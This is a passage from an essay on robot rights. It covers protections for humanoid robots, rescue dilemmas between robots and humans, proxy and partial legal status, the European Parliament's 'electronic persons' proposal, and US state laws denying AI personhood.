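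Relying on rites is less satisfactory when the robot leaves the ward. Kim and Strudler concede that rites work only in team-like communities and that people elsewhere should fall back on individual rights. They hope that new rituals can turn strangers into teammates, but a teenager who kicks the delivery robot in the car park has never shared a rite with it. He and the hospital that owns the robot can fall back on their rights, but the robot has none because Kim and Strudler advise against granting it any. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), Gunkel has explored the overlap between Confucian ethics and his own relational approach. His approach has a similar difficulty with outsiders.

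## Stronger protection for robots shaped like people

A law could forbid the teenager in the car park from kicking the delivery robot, even if the two had never shared a rite. Legislators would have to decide which robots the law covers. Cindy Friedman and Kamil Mamak both think this should depend partly on whether a robot is shaped like a person.

### Friedman's negative rights

Friedman (2022), in *Granting Negative Rights to Humanoid Robots*, argues that people should give humanoid robots negative rights, such as freedom from violence and freedom from discrimination. The idea of stopping at negative rights is a little older. According to Northeastern University's *Should robots have rights?*, it also appealed to the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Friedman's argument goes roughly like this:

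1. Humanoid robots resemble people, so people relate to them in a human-like way.
2. If people treat these robots immorally within such relations, they may damage their own moral fibre, or society's.
3. Negative rights would discourage people from treating the robots immorally.
4. So people should grant humanoid robots at least these rights.

The reasoning is close to Kant's and doesn't require the robot to be conscious. Friedman allows for another basis, since she wants the rights for the sake of human beings and "not necessarily only for the sake of robots".

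If the robot had only these rights, the teenager would have to stop kicking it, but nobody would have to charge it, repair it or help it up after a fall. The hospital could still sell it, and could presumably switch it off, because pressing a button seems unlikely to damage anyone's moral character.

The first premise has to explain why only humanoids get these rights. Kant's example was a dog, and the people in Darling's workshop refused to destroy robot dinosaurs, so a robot can arouse sympathy without looking human. Friedman (2025), in *The Ethics of Humanoid Robots*, claims that a human-like form makes people relate to a robot as if it were human far more than any other kind of robot does. If so, harshness towards a humanoid might carry over to people more easily, because humanoids look more like people. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and Kant's argument already depends on another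 untested one.

Friedman has also drawn on ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises people's relations with each other, to argue that robots shouldn't replace human company, because human relations contribute so much to moral development. This is a good reason to worry about someone who spends all her time with a humanoid, but negative rights for the robot would do little for her, since she might never hit it and still see nobody else. A law that treated humanoids a little more like people might even make them seem better company.

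### The humanoid and the robot dog

Suppose a hospital runs the same software on two delivery robots. One has two legs, two arms and a face, and the other walks on four legs like Spot. They understand the same requests and make the same noise when someone hits them.

In *Humanoid Robots Should Have More Rights than Robodogs* (2025), Mamak argues that the law should protect humanoid robots more than robot dogs. He thinks that a human shape places extra burdens on a robot's users, because mistreating a humanoid could harm people indirectly and sometimes directly. In his summary for a 2024 workshop, he adds that such mistreatment could be degrading for humans, and he emphasises what a robot represents.

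The best reason to care about a robot's shape may be what the robot represents. If a man hangs a scarecrow dressed as his neighbour from a tree, the neighbour can reasonably complain, even if the man never hurts anybody. Beating a robot with a woman's face and body could similarly express contempt for women, which beating a robot dog would not. This reason doesn't depend on any prediction about the attacker's habits. But it doesn't apply to every blow against a human shape, since hardly anyone finds it degrading when engineers smash crash-test dummies.

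Friedman sets a minimum level of protection for humanoids, while Mamak compares them with other robots. A legislature could follow Mamak by protecting humanoids and leaving robot dogs to property law, or by protecting both and punishing violence against humanoids more severely. Neither argument supports votes or wages for robots, since refusing a robot a vote doesn't resemble an attack on anyone.

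The experiment on the three abuse videos can't settle whether a human shape makes the difference that Mamak's argument needs. Yang and colleagues call their third robot, the Unitree, fully humanoid when they describe the method, but animal-like and four-legged when they report the written answers. The viewers' comments don't resolve this, since some compared it to an animal and one mentioned an object that "resembles a human". If the Unitree was a robot dog, viewers were about as angry on its behalf as they were for the two-legged robot, which counts against Mamak's argument. If it was a humanoid, the experiment had no robot dog to compare it with.

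Viewers suggested different laws for different robots. Many who saw the spider thought property law was enough. Some who saw the Unitree wanted robots to have protection "against harm from others and the right to exist". A robot's appearance may therefore affect which laws people want, though the videos differed in other ways too.

### Rights held by proxy

At the same workshop, Federico Cabitza and his co-authors offered a theory of rights that could support both proposals. They hold that rights are constraints on behaviour that a collective authority sets for the sake of communal harmony. On this theory, the holder of a right is only a proxy, and the right doesn't come from the holder's autonomy or consciousness. A sex robot, for example, would have rights because people worry that abusing it could make abusing humans seem normal.

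Cabitza and his co-authors see this as part of human "self-domestication", in which people accept limits on their disruptive tendencies. They would allow rights for any object that forms social bonds with people, so both a robot seal and a humanoid could qualify.

A proxy normally acts on someone's behalf, as when a shareholder's proxy votes for her at a meeting. The sex robot doesn't act for anyone, but only takes the place of a person whom somebody might abuse. In this respect it is like a traffic cone beside a hole in the road, which drivers may not move because doing so could endanger the workers in the hole. We could say that the cone holds a right as the workers' proxy, but it would be simpler to say that drivers must not move it.

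A right can be real even if it exists for someone else's benefit. For example, a trustee who looks after a child's money can sue anyone who takes it. But the trustee can make demands and decide what to do about a breach, whereas if the teenager kicked a robot with a proxy right, other people would have to complain and decide what to do with any damages. The legislature could also repeal the law the next day without wronging the robot. The robot would have a right in the text of the law, but the teenager would owe the duty to other people, so the law would be a rule about how people behave, even if breaking it led to prison.

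Cabitza and his co-authors could reply that everybody's rights are like this, so the robot's are no less genuine. This has some appeal as an account of law, since legislatures do create rights, often to keep order. It is much less convincing as an account of what people owe each other. Suppose a town would be calmer if the police regularly beat up one unpopular man. If rights exist only for communal harmony, it is hard to explain why withdrawing his protection would be wrong. Most people would say that he was the victim of the beatings, not a proxy for other victims. A theory that can't make that distinction makes robot rights easy to accept only by making human rights less secure.

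### A robot and a person in danger

In *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Mamak (2021) asks what should happen when protecting a robot would lead to a human's death. He was alarmed by an experiment in which people decided whether to sacrifice one individual (a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot) to save a group of people from death or serious injury. Participants who attributed feelings to a robot were less willing to sacrifice it.

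Mamak works out what four approaches to moral status imply about a choice between a robot and a human:

| What moral status depends on | Whom to save |
|---|---|
| The robot's own properties | The human, if the robot has something like an insect's intelligence. There is no general answer if the two are equals, and perhaps the robot should come first if it surpasses humans. |
| Kant's indirect duties | The human, because the robot has no moral status of its own. |
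| Relationships | Probably the human, because the relationships that matter start from humans. |
| Environmental ethics | The human, on human-centred versions. Versions that value whole ecosystems may give a different answer. |

The answer about relationships is doubtful. Mamak himself reports Coeckelbergh's suggestion that the relational approach is human-centred in its view of knowledge but not necessarily in its view of morality. The nursing-home resident has a long relationship with her robot and none with a stranger, so the approach might imply that she should save the robot.

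Mamak mentions a gorilla that a worker at Cincinnati Zoo killed in 2016 to protect a three-year-old child. Some environmental ethicists were unsure whether the worker did the right thing. But a robot is easier to replace than a gorilla, so even someone who had doubts about killing the gorilla could save a human rather than a robot without hesitation.

The law is clearer, at least in Poland. Under Article 162 of the Polish Criminal Code, someone who fails to help a person in immediate danger of death or grievous bodily harm can go to prison for up to three years, unless helping would put the rescuer or another person in similar danger. Mamak imagines a witness who could save a burning man only by smothering the flames with an expensive coat. The witness must sacrifice the coat, and for the same reason would have to sacrifice a robot.

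Mamak goes too far in concluding that anyone who hesitates to sacrifice a robot in these dilemmas would be committing a crime. A moment's hesitation isn't a failure to help if the help still comes in time, and under English law, for example, strangers have no general duty to rescue each other. His main point, that the law puts human lives above robots, doesn't depend on either detail.

We learn little from the rescue case about how weighty a robot's protection should be. A human life would also outweigh a coat, a painting or a horse, and even a hard right can give way to something so important. It would be more useful to know whether people may smash a humanoid to stop it from delaying a train.

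### When the rescuer can't tell

Suppose a passer-by pulls a humanoid robot from a burning car because she thinks it is a passenger, and the real passenger dies. Mamak points out that the rescuer commits no crime, because criminal responsibility depends on what she believed. The law has still failed to protect the passenger. Similarly, someone who attacks a robot he mistakes for a human could be guilty of attempting to attack a human.

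Mamak considers this a practical problem for Danaher's view that people should treat robots as they treat the beings whose behaviour the robots match. He recommends that people be able to recognise a humanoid as a robot at first glance, even from a distance, perhaps by a light or an object sticking out of its head. He would accept limiting this rule to places where lives are at risk, such as roads, and would exempt sex robots in private homes. He also recommends that humanoids signal to self-driving cars and other machines that they aren't human, though sensors that detect body heat might make this unnecessary.

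These measures would prevent mistakes, but they wouldn't help if a rescuer knew that the humanoid was a robot and felt sorry for it anyway. Mamak wants society to teach people to sacrifice robots "no matter how cute and human-like". His later proposal, a law that protects humanoids more than robot dogs, might make people more reluctant to sacrifice a humanoid. The two ideas are compatible, just as the law can forbid burglars to break down a door and still let firefighters do it. But people would have to learn both rules and remember which one applies in an emergency.

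### What a robot's right to life would protect

For his rescue case, Mamak defines a robot's "right to life" as a right against complete destruction. He asks whether a robot is "dead" if someone destroys its body but all its data survive online. By his definition, this would seem not to breach the right. He also doubts that every being with moral standing has a right to life, since the law lets a farmer kill an animal but punishes him for treating it cruelly.

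Suppose the hospital's humanoid copies its memory to a server every night. If a lorry crushes the robot at noon, the hospital can load the copy into a new body, and only that morning's memories are lost. If the lorry breaks only an arm, a mechanic can replace the arm. A right to life might therefore protect the copy on the server more than the robot's body.

It is less clear what the right would protect if the hospital loaded the same memory into two bodies and then erased one of them. Arnold and Scheutz, in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, discuss the difference between a robot as a general type of system and as a particular machine, and note that one control system can have several bodies. Losing one body might then be more like losing a hand than dying.

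Whether a robot has a copy also affects whom to save. Mamak suggests that if robots were like humans in the ways that matter, a general rule of saving humans first could be discrimination. But two beings with equal moral status can have different amounts to lose. If the robot would lose only a morning because a copy of it survives, and the human would lose the rest of her life, a rescuer could save the human without treating the robot as inferior.

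Friedman's and Mamak's arguments give a reason to stop a man from smashing a humanoid robot with a hammer, even if its memory is safe on a server, because the attack looks like violence against a person. They give hardly any reason to stop a technician from quietly deleting the only copy of a robot's memory, although a robot that cared about its future would have more to fear from the technician. Protection based on shape is therefore not a modest version of a right to life, because it may not cover the loss that would matter most to such a robot.

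### Whether shape is arbitrary

One of Yang and colleagues' viewers objected that nobody would protect a toaster, and that a toaster resembling a human being is "still a toaster."

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks a human shape gives a robot moral status. But Friedman and Mamak can agree with the viewer about the toaster and still ask what beating it does to people. Similarly, a country may protect its flag more than other cloth without supposing that the flag's cloth is special.

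The objection would be much stronger if robots had feelings. If the hospital's humanoid and its robot dog suffered equally, protecting the humanoid more because of its face would be unfair to the dog. Mamak's rescue paper cites the view that a robot's qualities should matter, not the materials it is made from, and the same seems true of its shape. The law could still punish attacks on humanoids more severely for people's sake, but it would also need to protect both robots for their own sake.

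In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel proposes another way to protect robots by kind, which is to base their entitlements on membership in a group, or "quasi species". He thinks people are right to fear that robot rights could erode human rights, and he attributes this risk to the usual practice of basing a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics. Membership need not depend on looks, so the humanoid and the robot dog might belong to the same group, though somebody would have to set the boundaries between groups.

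### Buying protection with a face

If the law gave humanoid robots stronger protection, a company could put a face on its delivery robots to get tougher penalties for vandals. Yang and colleagues already advise designers to add human-like features where abuse is likely, and such a law would give companies another reason to do it.

How easily they could do it depends on what counts as a humanoid. Nyholm and colleagues (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, define a humanoid as a robot designed to look and behave like a human being. Their examples range from the stylised Pepper to the extremely realistic Erica. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) defines a humanoid as a robot designed to use doors, stairs, tools and other human-scale things, and to give signals that people can read. This definition doesn't require a realistic face, and it includes robots on wheels. A warehouse robot with arms might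 therefore qualify, even though nobody would mistake it for a person.

*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes anthropomorphism, the perception of human-like qualities in a robot, from anthropomimesis, the design of such qualities into it. A law based on design would be easier to apply, but companies could choose to build robots that qualify for protection. A law based on perception would fit Friedman's argument better, because the supposed damage comes from how people relate to the robot. But a court would have to find out how people saw each model, and their view might change as they got used to it.

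Mamak's mention of extra burdens suggests a partial reply. Protection for humanoids would also bind their owners, so the company couldn't let its own staff beat the robots for fun. But a company that never wanted to beat its robots would lose very little. The marking rule might be a better deterrent, because the company would have to pay for a warning light as well as the face.

Bryson would rather deal with the problem through design. She thinks robots shouldn't look like beings that deserve empathy, because that deceives people. Mamak reports that Danaher expects the drive to build such robots to be too strong for any legal or moral norms, and that Gunkel doubts anyone could enforce Bryson's recommendation. Mamak agrees that a general ban is unrealistic and compares it to banning knives, which are dangerous but too useful to give up. This is a reasonable case against banning all humanoids,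 but a rule against putting faces on delivery robots would be much narrower. The United States already sets a similar limit on realism by requiring manufacturers to put bright markings on toy guns.

### Discrimination against a machine

Freedom from violence is fairly easy to understand for a robot, but freedom from discrimination isn't. If the hospital sent the robot dog on all the interesting errands and left the humanoid in a cupboard, and neither robot cared, it is unclear how the humanoid would be worse off. People choose between machines all the time without discriminating against them, as when a customer refuses to buy a red car.

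Friedman's human-centred argument suggests a better interpretation. Patients might insult a humanoid because it has dark skin or a woman's voice, but be polite to an otherwise identical robot that looks like a white man. The insults would express contempt for real people, some of whom might be listening. *Social Robots and Society* describes a related worry that female robots in service and care work could reinforce assumptions about what women should do. *An Ontic-ontological Theory for Ethics of Designing Social Robots*, which takes Black African women as its case, argues that a humanoid's engineers have a moral responsibility because cultural and political influences on its appearance can have far-reaching effects.

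These are serious concerns, but they don't show that a robot needs a right against discrimination. Engineers cause part of the problem when they give every cleaning robot a woman's voice. They could do this even if every user treated the robots politely, so a right that restrained only users wouldn't prevent it. The hospital could also forbid patients' racist insults, whether they were aimed at a robot, a nurse or no one.

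A broad right against discrimination would also be hard to combine with Mamak's recommendations that humanoids carry a visible mark and that rescuers put humans first. A right that forbade treating humanoids differently from people would rule out both recommendations. If the right instead allowed any difference that protects people, it would be unclear what it added to a rule against contempt for the people the robots resemble.

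## Electronic persons and partial legal status

Friedman and Mamak want the law to protect robots from people. Supporters of the best-known official proposal to give robots a legal status had almost the opposite aim. They wanted to make sure that someone pays when a robot injures a person.

### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The phrase "electronic persons" became famous through *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that the European Parliament adopted on 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider six ways of handling damage that robots cause. Five involved insurance, compensation funds, limits on liability and a public register. The sixth was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

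The text is less radical than its reputation suggests. It was not binding, because the Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose a law. Members also stated that, for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In an annex on what the new liability rules should contain, they asked for compulsory insurance and a fund but left out electronic persons.

Those who proposed electronic personhood were worried about a gap in the existing liability rules. Suppose a delivery robot leaves the factory in perfect order, learns a shortcut over several months and knocks down a pedestrian. To claim from the manufacturer under the European rules of the time, the pedestrian would have had to prove that there was damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the robot had no defect and nobody could have foreseen the shortcut, she might have had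 no one to sue. If the robot were an electronic person with money set aside for it, she could at least sue the robot.

The European Parliament's committee draft, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission* (2016), referred to electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations". The resolution adopted the next year mentions only the obligation to pay. In Hohfeld's terms, the robots would have had duties but no claims, roughly as Ivanov and Gunkel's respondents preferred. Members also discussed joint activity between humans and robots, the subject of Löhr's argument, but they wanted robots to be predictable and easy to direct, and didn't ask what a human partner might owe a robot.

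The proposal attracted a lot of criticism, including an open letter that *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) cites among the academic responses. Mocanu (2022) reports in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that European institutions came to see robots' lack of money as the main practical problem, since anyone liable for damages needs assets to pay them. Somebody would have to give the robot those assets, and could just as well buy insurance.

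A more serious worry is that companies would use their robots to avoid liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi hit a pedestrian. The owner of the taxi business had split it into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance, and New York's highest court held that the pedestrian hadn't alleged enough to make him pay personally. A robot company could similarly give each of its machines a small fund and avoid paying anything beyond it. Birhane (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, warns more generally that talk of robot rights could put today's AI industry beyond the reach of the law.

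Mocanu reports the opposite argument, that legal personality would strengthen liability. The pedestrian could claim from the robot directly, without having to work out which of a dozen firms around the world had designed, trained or sold it. This would be an advantage, but compulsory insurance could provide it too, and nobody would have to decide whether a robot is a person.

By 2020 the Parliament had changed its mind and saw "no need" to give AI systems legal personality. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems pay for damage even if they were not at fault, and that the law presume fault in operators of other systems. In 2022 Mocanu thought it was too early to call this a final retreat, because the original resolution had been about the long run. The European Union's later AI Act puts duties on the companies that make and use AI systems and creates no electronic persons.

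### Paro's household and Sophia's citizenship

In 2010 the Japanese city of Nanto gave Paro, the robot seal, a *koseki*, or household registration. A koseki officially records a family's births, marriages and deaths, and proves its members' Japanese nationality. Paro's seems to have had no legal effect. Nobody has identified a right it gave Paro or a duty it gave anyone towards the robot.

In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid made by Hanson Robotics. Sophia's citizenship has no known legal effect. A citizen can't be a company's property, but Hanson Robotics apparently went on owning Sophia. Gellers (2021), in *Rights for Robots*, quotes critics who called the announcement "a careful piece of marketing" and said it eroded human rights. According to Harris and Anthis, Tokyo granted residence to a chatbot, also in 2017.

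The Parliament had considered a status for robots that would have legal effects, but it showed no concern for the robots themselves. Nanto and Saudi Arabia made welcoming gestures that had no legal effect. A gesture like Nanto's could still affect how people behave, but according to Coeckelbergh, a declaration changes a robot's standing only if people's habits also change. The residents who stroke Paro formed that habit without the city's help.

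### How the law already divides status

In 2015 a New York judge, Barbara Jaffe, had to decide whether two chimpanzees could be legal persons. She wrote that legal personhood has no "in-between" position. That may be true of the word "person", but lawmakers often grant the same entity some rights and withhold others.

| | Who holds the claim | Who enforces it | Could it express concern for a robot? |
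|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company | Its directors and lawyers | Hardly, because its rights serve the people behind it |
| Animal protected by a cruelty law | Usually not the animal, since the law only forbids people to do certain things | Police and prosecutors | Yes, if the robot could suffer |
| River with legal personality | The river | Guardians, or in Ecuador anyone who asks the authorities to act | Yes, if the guardians knew what was good for the robot |
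| Holder of partial legal capacity in Germany | The holder, for particular purposes | A representative, such as a parent or a company's founders | Yes, although current proposals have other aims |

A company can own a van and sue the driver who dents it, but it can't marry or vote. *Beyond Personhood* argues that the law has given personhood to companies, trusts and environmental entities because it was useful for governing, not because they were moral agents. The argument is most convincing for companies. If the nursing home's rental firm set up a company for each robot, each company would have rights and would own its robot as property.

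Cruelty laws show that the law can protect a being for its own sake without giving it a right. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, cites the Oregon case of *Justice v. Vercher*, in which the plaintiff was a neglected horse called Justice. The state could punish his former owner, who had pleaded guilty to neglect, but in 2022 the court of appeals held that a horse can't sue. A legislature could copy this arrangement for robots, as Darling proposes. But if the robots couldn't feel anything, the law would be for people's benefit, even if the wording were the same.

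Changing a legal label can achieve little. Several European countries have declared that animals are not things, but Mocanu observes that their laws still treat animals much like goods. She also describes a more substantial proposal, which would make animals "nonpersonal subjects of law" whose only right is to have their interests considered and weighed against others in any legal decision that affects them.

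If a robot had interests, partial legal status would suit it fairly well. For example, before a hospital could delete the only copy of a robot's memory, someone would have to present the robot's side. The hospital could still delete the memory for an ordinary reason, such as cost, but if it approved the deletion without a hearing, a court could cancel the decision. The robot's claim would be easy to outweigh but would have a formal remedy, so it would be neither a hard right nor a soft one.

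Some rivers hold legal rights and have people to speak for them. Gellers lists the Whanganui in New Zealand, the Ganges in India and the Atrato in Colombia. Two people act for the Whanganui, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. Within months, India's supreme court suspended the ruling that gave the Ganges rights, after the state government asked, among other things, who would be liable if the river flooded.

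Guardians from outside the nursing home and the rental company could decide whether to excuse the grandson for cracking the robot's joint, but they would also need to know what interests they were protecting. The Whanganui's guardians can check the river's health by looking at pollution and fish. A robot's guardians could insist that it stay charged, but on DeGrazia's view it has no interest in electricity unless it can feel. They might end up relying on the manufacturer to tell them what was good for it.

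### A gradient of legal persons

Partial legal capacity, or *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, is the German idea that someone or something can have legal capacity under particular rules and no others. Legal writers defined it in the 1930s, when the Nazi state used a distorted version to strip Jews of their rights. It survived in court decisions about unborn children and companies not yet registered. An unborn child can inherit from a father who dies before the birth. The child has very few rights, but they exist for the child's own benefit, so partial capacity doesn't have to serve a business purpose.

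Mocanu examines a version of partial legal status that would treat AI systems as "sophisticated servants" with whatever legal capacities they need for that job. They would start with none, and the law would add capacities as someone justified them. This avoids a problem with full personhood, under which lawmakers would have to explain why a robot person should not have employment or constitutional rights.

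Mocanu explains this using the legal theorist Visa Kurki's bundle theory. What Liebman calls the orthodox theory defines a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of features, such as holding claims, making contracts and being liable for damage, and no single feature is necessary or sufficient. An AI system that mattered for its own sake could have claims against people. The theory suggests that AI systems don't matter for their own sake, so they could hold claims only while running a project humans have defined, as a bank's trading program might.

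It is hard to say how many of these features make a person, because removing any one of them never seems to make the difference. Mocanu therefore prefers to think of legal personhood as a gradient. She compares it to mixing colours, where the result depends on which colours you add and how much of each. A company has extensive property rights but no family life, while a robot might be able to order a nursing home's supplies but own nothing.

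The gradient describes existing law well, but it doesn't solve the problem of the heap. Mocanu allows that there could be a threshold for being a person but doubts that there are necessary conditions for reaching it. That would be little help to a judge who had to decide whether a robot was enough of a person to sue. The judge could ask only whether the legislature had given this robot a right to sue, which is a much easier question, but answering it wouldn't require the gradient.

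A deeper objection is that this scheme bases a robot's rights on its function, meaning what it does for people. The nursing-home robot might get the power to reorder pills, but it would be protected from the grandson only as far as it needs a working arm to deliver them. This seems fine for a machine with no interests, but if a robot could suffer, it would be alarming for it to start with no protections and gain each one only after somebody justified it. Mocanu notes that the law can't take away people's human rights, but a robot would have no such minimum.

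### Which robots would qualify

Gellers asks under what conditions *some* robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights, and looks for an answer in the law on animals and nature. He compares court cases from around the world in which people have claimed rights for non-humans. His framework starts with an entity's properties, or other mechanisms for recognising it, and moves to the kinds of personhood it might qualify for, then to a status and finally to particular rights. A robot could therefore qualify for one kind of personhood but not another. He combines this framework with an environmental ethic that gives moral and legal consideration to non-humans, and applies both to animal-like companion robots and humanoid sex robots.

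The approach has the advantage of treating personhood as several things, but it relies heavily on the comparison with nature. *Tool or Colleague* is rightly suspicious of how arguments for AI rights follow earlier arguments for companies, foetuses, animals and trees, as if each were the next step in the law's progress. The Whanganui River got its status because Māori tribes who regard it as an ancestor had fought over it for generations. A delivery robot made last spring has no comparable history, and its maker will probably withdraw it in a few years.

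Robots also use mined metals and a good deal of electricity, so a river's guardians and a robot's guardians could easily end up on opposite sides of a case. Gellers could fairly reply that his framework sorts robots and that many would fail its test. But his argument then depends on that test, and the success of the rivers gives us little help in judging it.

Fasel, who would base robots' entitlements on the group they belong to, is more worried about how robot rights would affect people. If the law gave individuals rights for their intelligence or self-awareness, a clever robot might have a better claim to them than a newborn baby or a man with advanced dementia. This fear has some basis, since EJIL: Talk!'s *Robots and Human Rights* describes writers who think that cognitive abilities decide how much someone matters, and that future AI will therefore deserve a higher moral and legal status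 than human beings.

Fasel avoids this by adapting an idea from his work on animal rights, where the group is the species. Robots have no species, so he defines a "quasi-species" as a group of beings that resemble each other more than they resemble members of other groups, and that can't be divided further. A robot couldn't move up the scale by outperforming a human, and one with a broken language system would have the same rights as the rest of its group, just as a person in a coma has the same human rights as anyone else.

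The main difficulty is choosing which groups get rights. If a quasi-species qualifies because its typical members can feel or reason, rights still depend on individual characteristics, and someone could still rank the groups by intelligence. If it qualifies for some other reason, it is hard to see why delivery robots might be included and lifts might not. Fasel's approach would still protect the man with dementia better than testing each person would, since he would keep his rights whatever the law decided about robots. It would do less for an unusual robot, because if one machine in ten thousand became able to suffer, it would have only the rights given to the machines that couldn't.

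The groups would also be unstable. Animals take many generations to form a new species, but a company can send new software to half its robots overnight. The two halves would then have identical bodies but behave quite differently, and it isn't clear whether they would still belong to the same quasi-species.

### State laws against AI personhood

While these theories were developing, some American states passed statutes ruling out AI personhood. The first was the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The current text, in the Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2026), states that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted ...". It also preserves the status of municipalities, companies and other organisations that the state recognised before July 2022.

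Utah followed with the Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood in artificial intelligence, animals, plants, land, bodies of water or weather. The ban applies to the courts and the legislature itself.

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws were concerned about more than robots. Liebman reports that Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues in Idaho about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, places both laws in a wider campaign against rights for nature. Utah's sponsor said that his bill identified personhood as "a human being, and that's it", although the statute's definition mentions persons other than individuals. Liebman concludes that the laws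 fit neither the orthodox theory nor the bundle theory, and that debates about personhood are a way of conducting political disputes about who matters.

It is unclear how much the Utah law forbids. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual, or of another kind of person such as a company. If that means the whole set, the state could give a robot one small right without making it a person. If it means any such right, the state couldn't give a robot even the right to a hearing before deletion. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, went to court over the statute, and its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional.

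A law against kicking robots would probably be allowed under either reading, because it would put a duty on people without giving the robot anything. Utah's list also includes animals, and the state still punishes cruelty to them. These statutes therefore rule out hard rights for robots but allow indirect protection.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) goes further and would declare AI systems nonsentient as well as denying them personhood. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, explains that AI systems could not marry, own property, run a business or bear liability, and that the people who use them could be liable instead. Declaring AI systems nonsentient is strange because legislators can tell judges to ignore evidence that a machine feels pain, but they can't change whether it does. The bill was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating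 AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states that have introduced or passed laws of this kind, but it includes North Dakota's act of 2023, which began as a ban. Liebman points out that legislators removed the ban before passing the act, and what remains is a general definition of the word "person". The Regulatory Review lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but the legislature had passed it by 20 April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Bills were also pending in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington.

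The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature, but it overstates their effect when it says that they close the question permanently. A later legislature can repeal a statute, even one that forbids the legislature itself to act. Until then, the laws prevent courts from responding, so if good evidence appeared that a robot could suffer, a judge in Utah would have to wait for the legislature to change the law.

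Several sponsors have a more practical reason to reject personhood for robots. They don't want companies to use it to avoid paying victims. The same concern about compensation led the European Parliament to consider personhood, as a way to make sure victims were paid. The author of Oklahoma's bill, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, worries that a firm could blame its self-driving car for a crash. Ohio's sponsor told News From The States that courts must be able to blame the human, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

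California deals with this worry more directly. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a rule, in force since January 2026, for people who develop, modify or use an AI system. If someone sues them for harm, they can't argue that the system caused it autonomously. The rule doesn't require a position on what AI systems are, and it would leave the state free to protect them later if a reason emerged.

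A New York law signed in October 2026 also forbids companion chatbots to suggest to anyone under 18 that they are real people with emotions, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. It takes effect in January, and the state's attorney general can sue developers who break it. Robovie's script, which led many children to defend the robot, had it say that a remark had hurt its feelings. A companion chatbot that said the same to a nine-year-old might well break this law, so the script could count as something children need protection from.

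### Courtesy and fairness in court

Existing legal concepts can express most of the weightier kinds of consideration people might owe robots. The law can forbid people to smash a robot, require a hearing before someone deletes it, appoint a guardian for it, or let it sign for a delivery. A legislature could easily write a hard right for robots, but it would be difficult to find a robot with something for the right to protect.

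Legal status would be less useful for smaller claims, such as a claim to polite treatment. Ines, the nurse who called the delivery robot a stupid bin, treated it rudely. Courts can deal with rudeness, and insulting someone is a crime in Germany, but the offence is against a person's honour, and the robot has no known honour or feelings to injure. The best evidence against Ines would probably be the robot's own recording, so the hospital would have to monitor its nurses all night to guard against remarks that do the robot no known harm. If the judge ordered her to apologise, the apology would be insincere and the robot would be no better off.

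Fairness within a task has a similar problem. When Arnold turns up two hours late with the wrong timber, Anita's owner may be able to claim for the lost time under a contract. Anita's own complaint is that he should have rung, and no court would hear that even from a human partner, or hear a walker whose friend sets too fast a pace or a child whose turn at I Spy ended early. These claims depend on people being willing to listen to each other, and a lawsuit usually means that they have stopped. By the working definition, a soft right would stop being one if a court enforced it.

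The case for legal protection might change if robots could feel. The law acts against harassment at work, and a sentient robot whose colleagues humiliated it every night would have a similar case. Minor discourtesies, such as not saying good morning to the robot, still wouldn't need a court, just as the law doesn't punish every unkind word between human colleagues.

For now, the law may be needed more to protect people who are rude to robots than to protect the robots. If the hospital tried to dismiss Ines over one insult to a machine, she would need an employment tribunal to protect her. The senior nurse on the ward can ask staff to be more polite to the robots if that is all the hospital wants.
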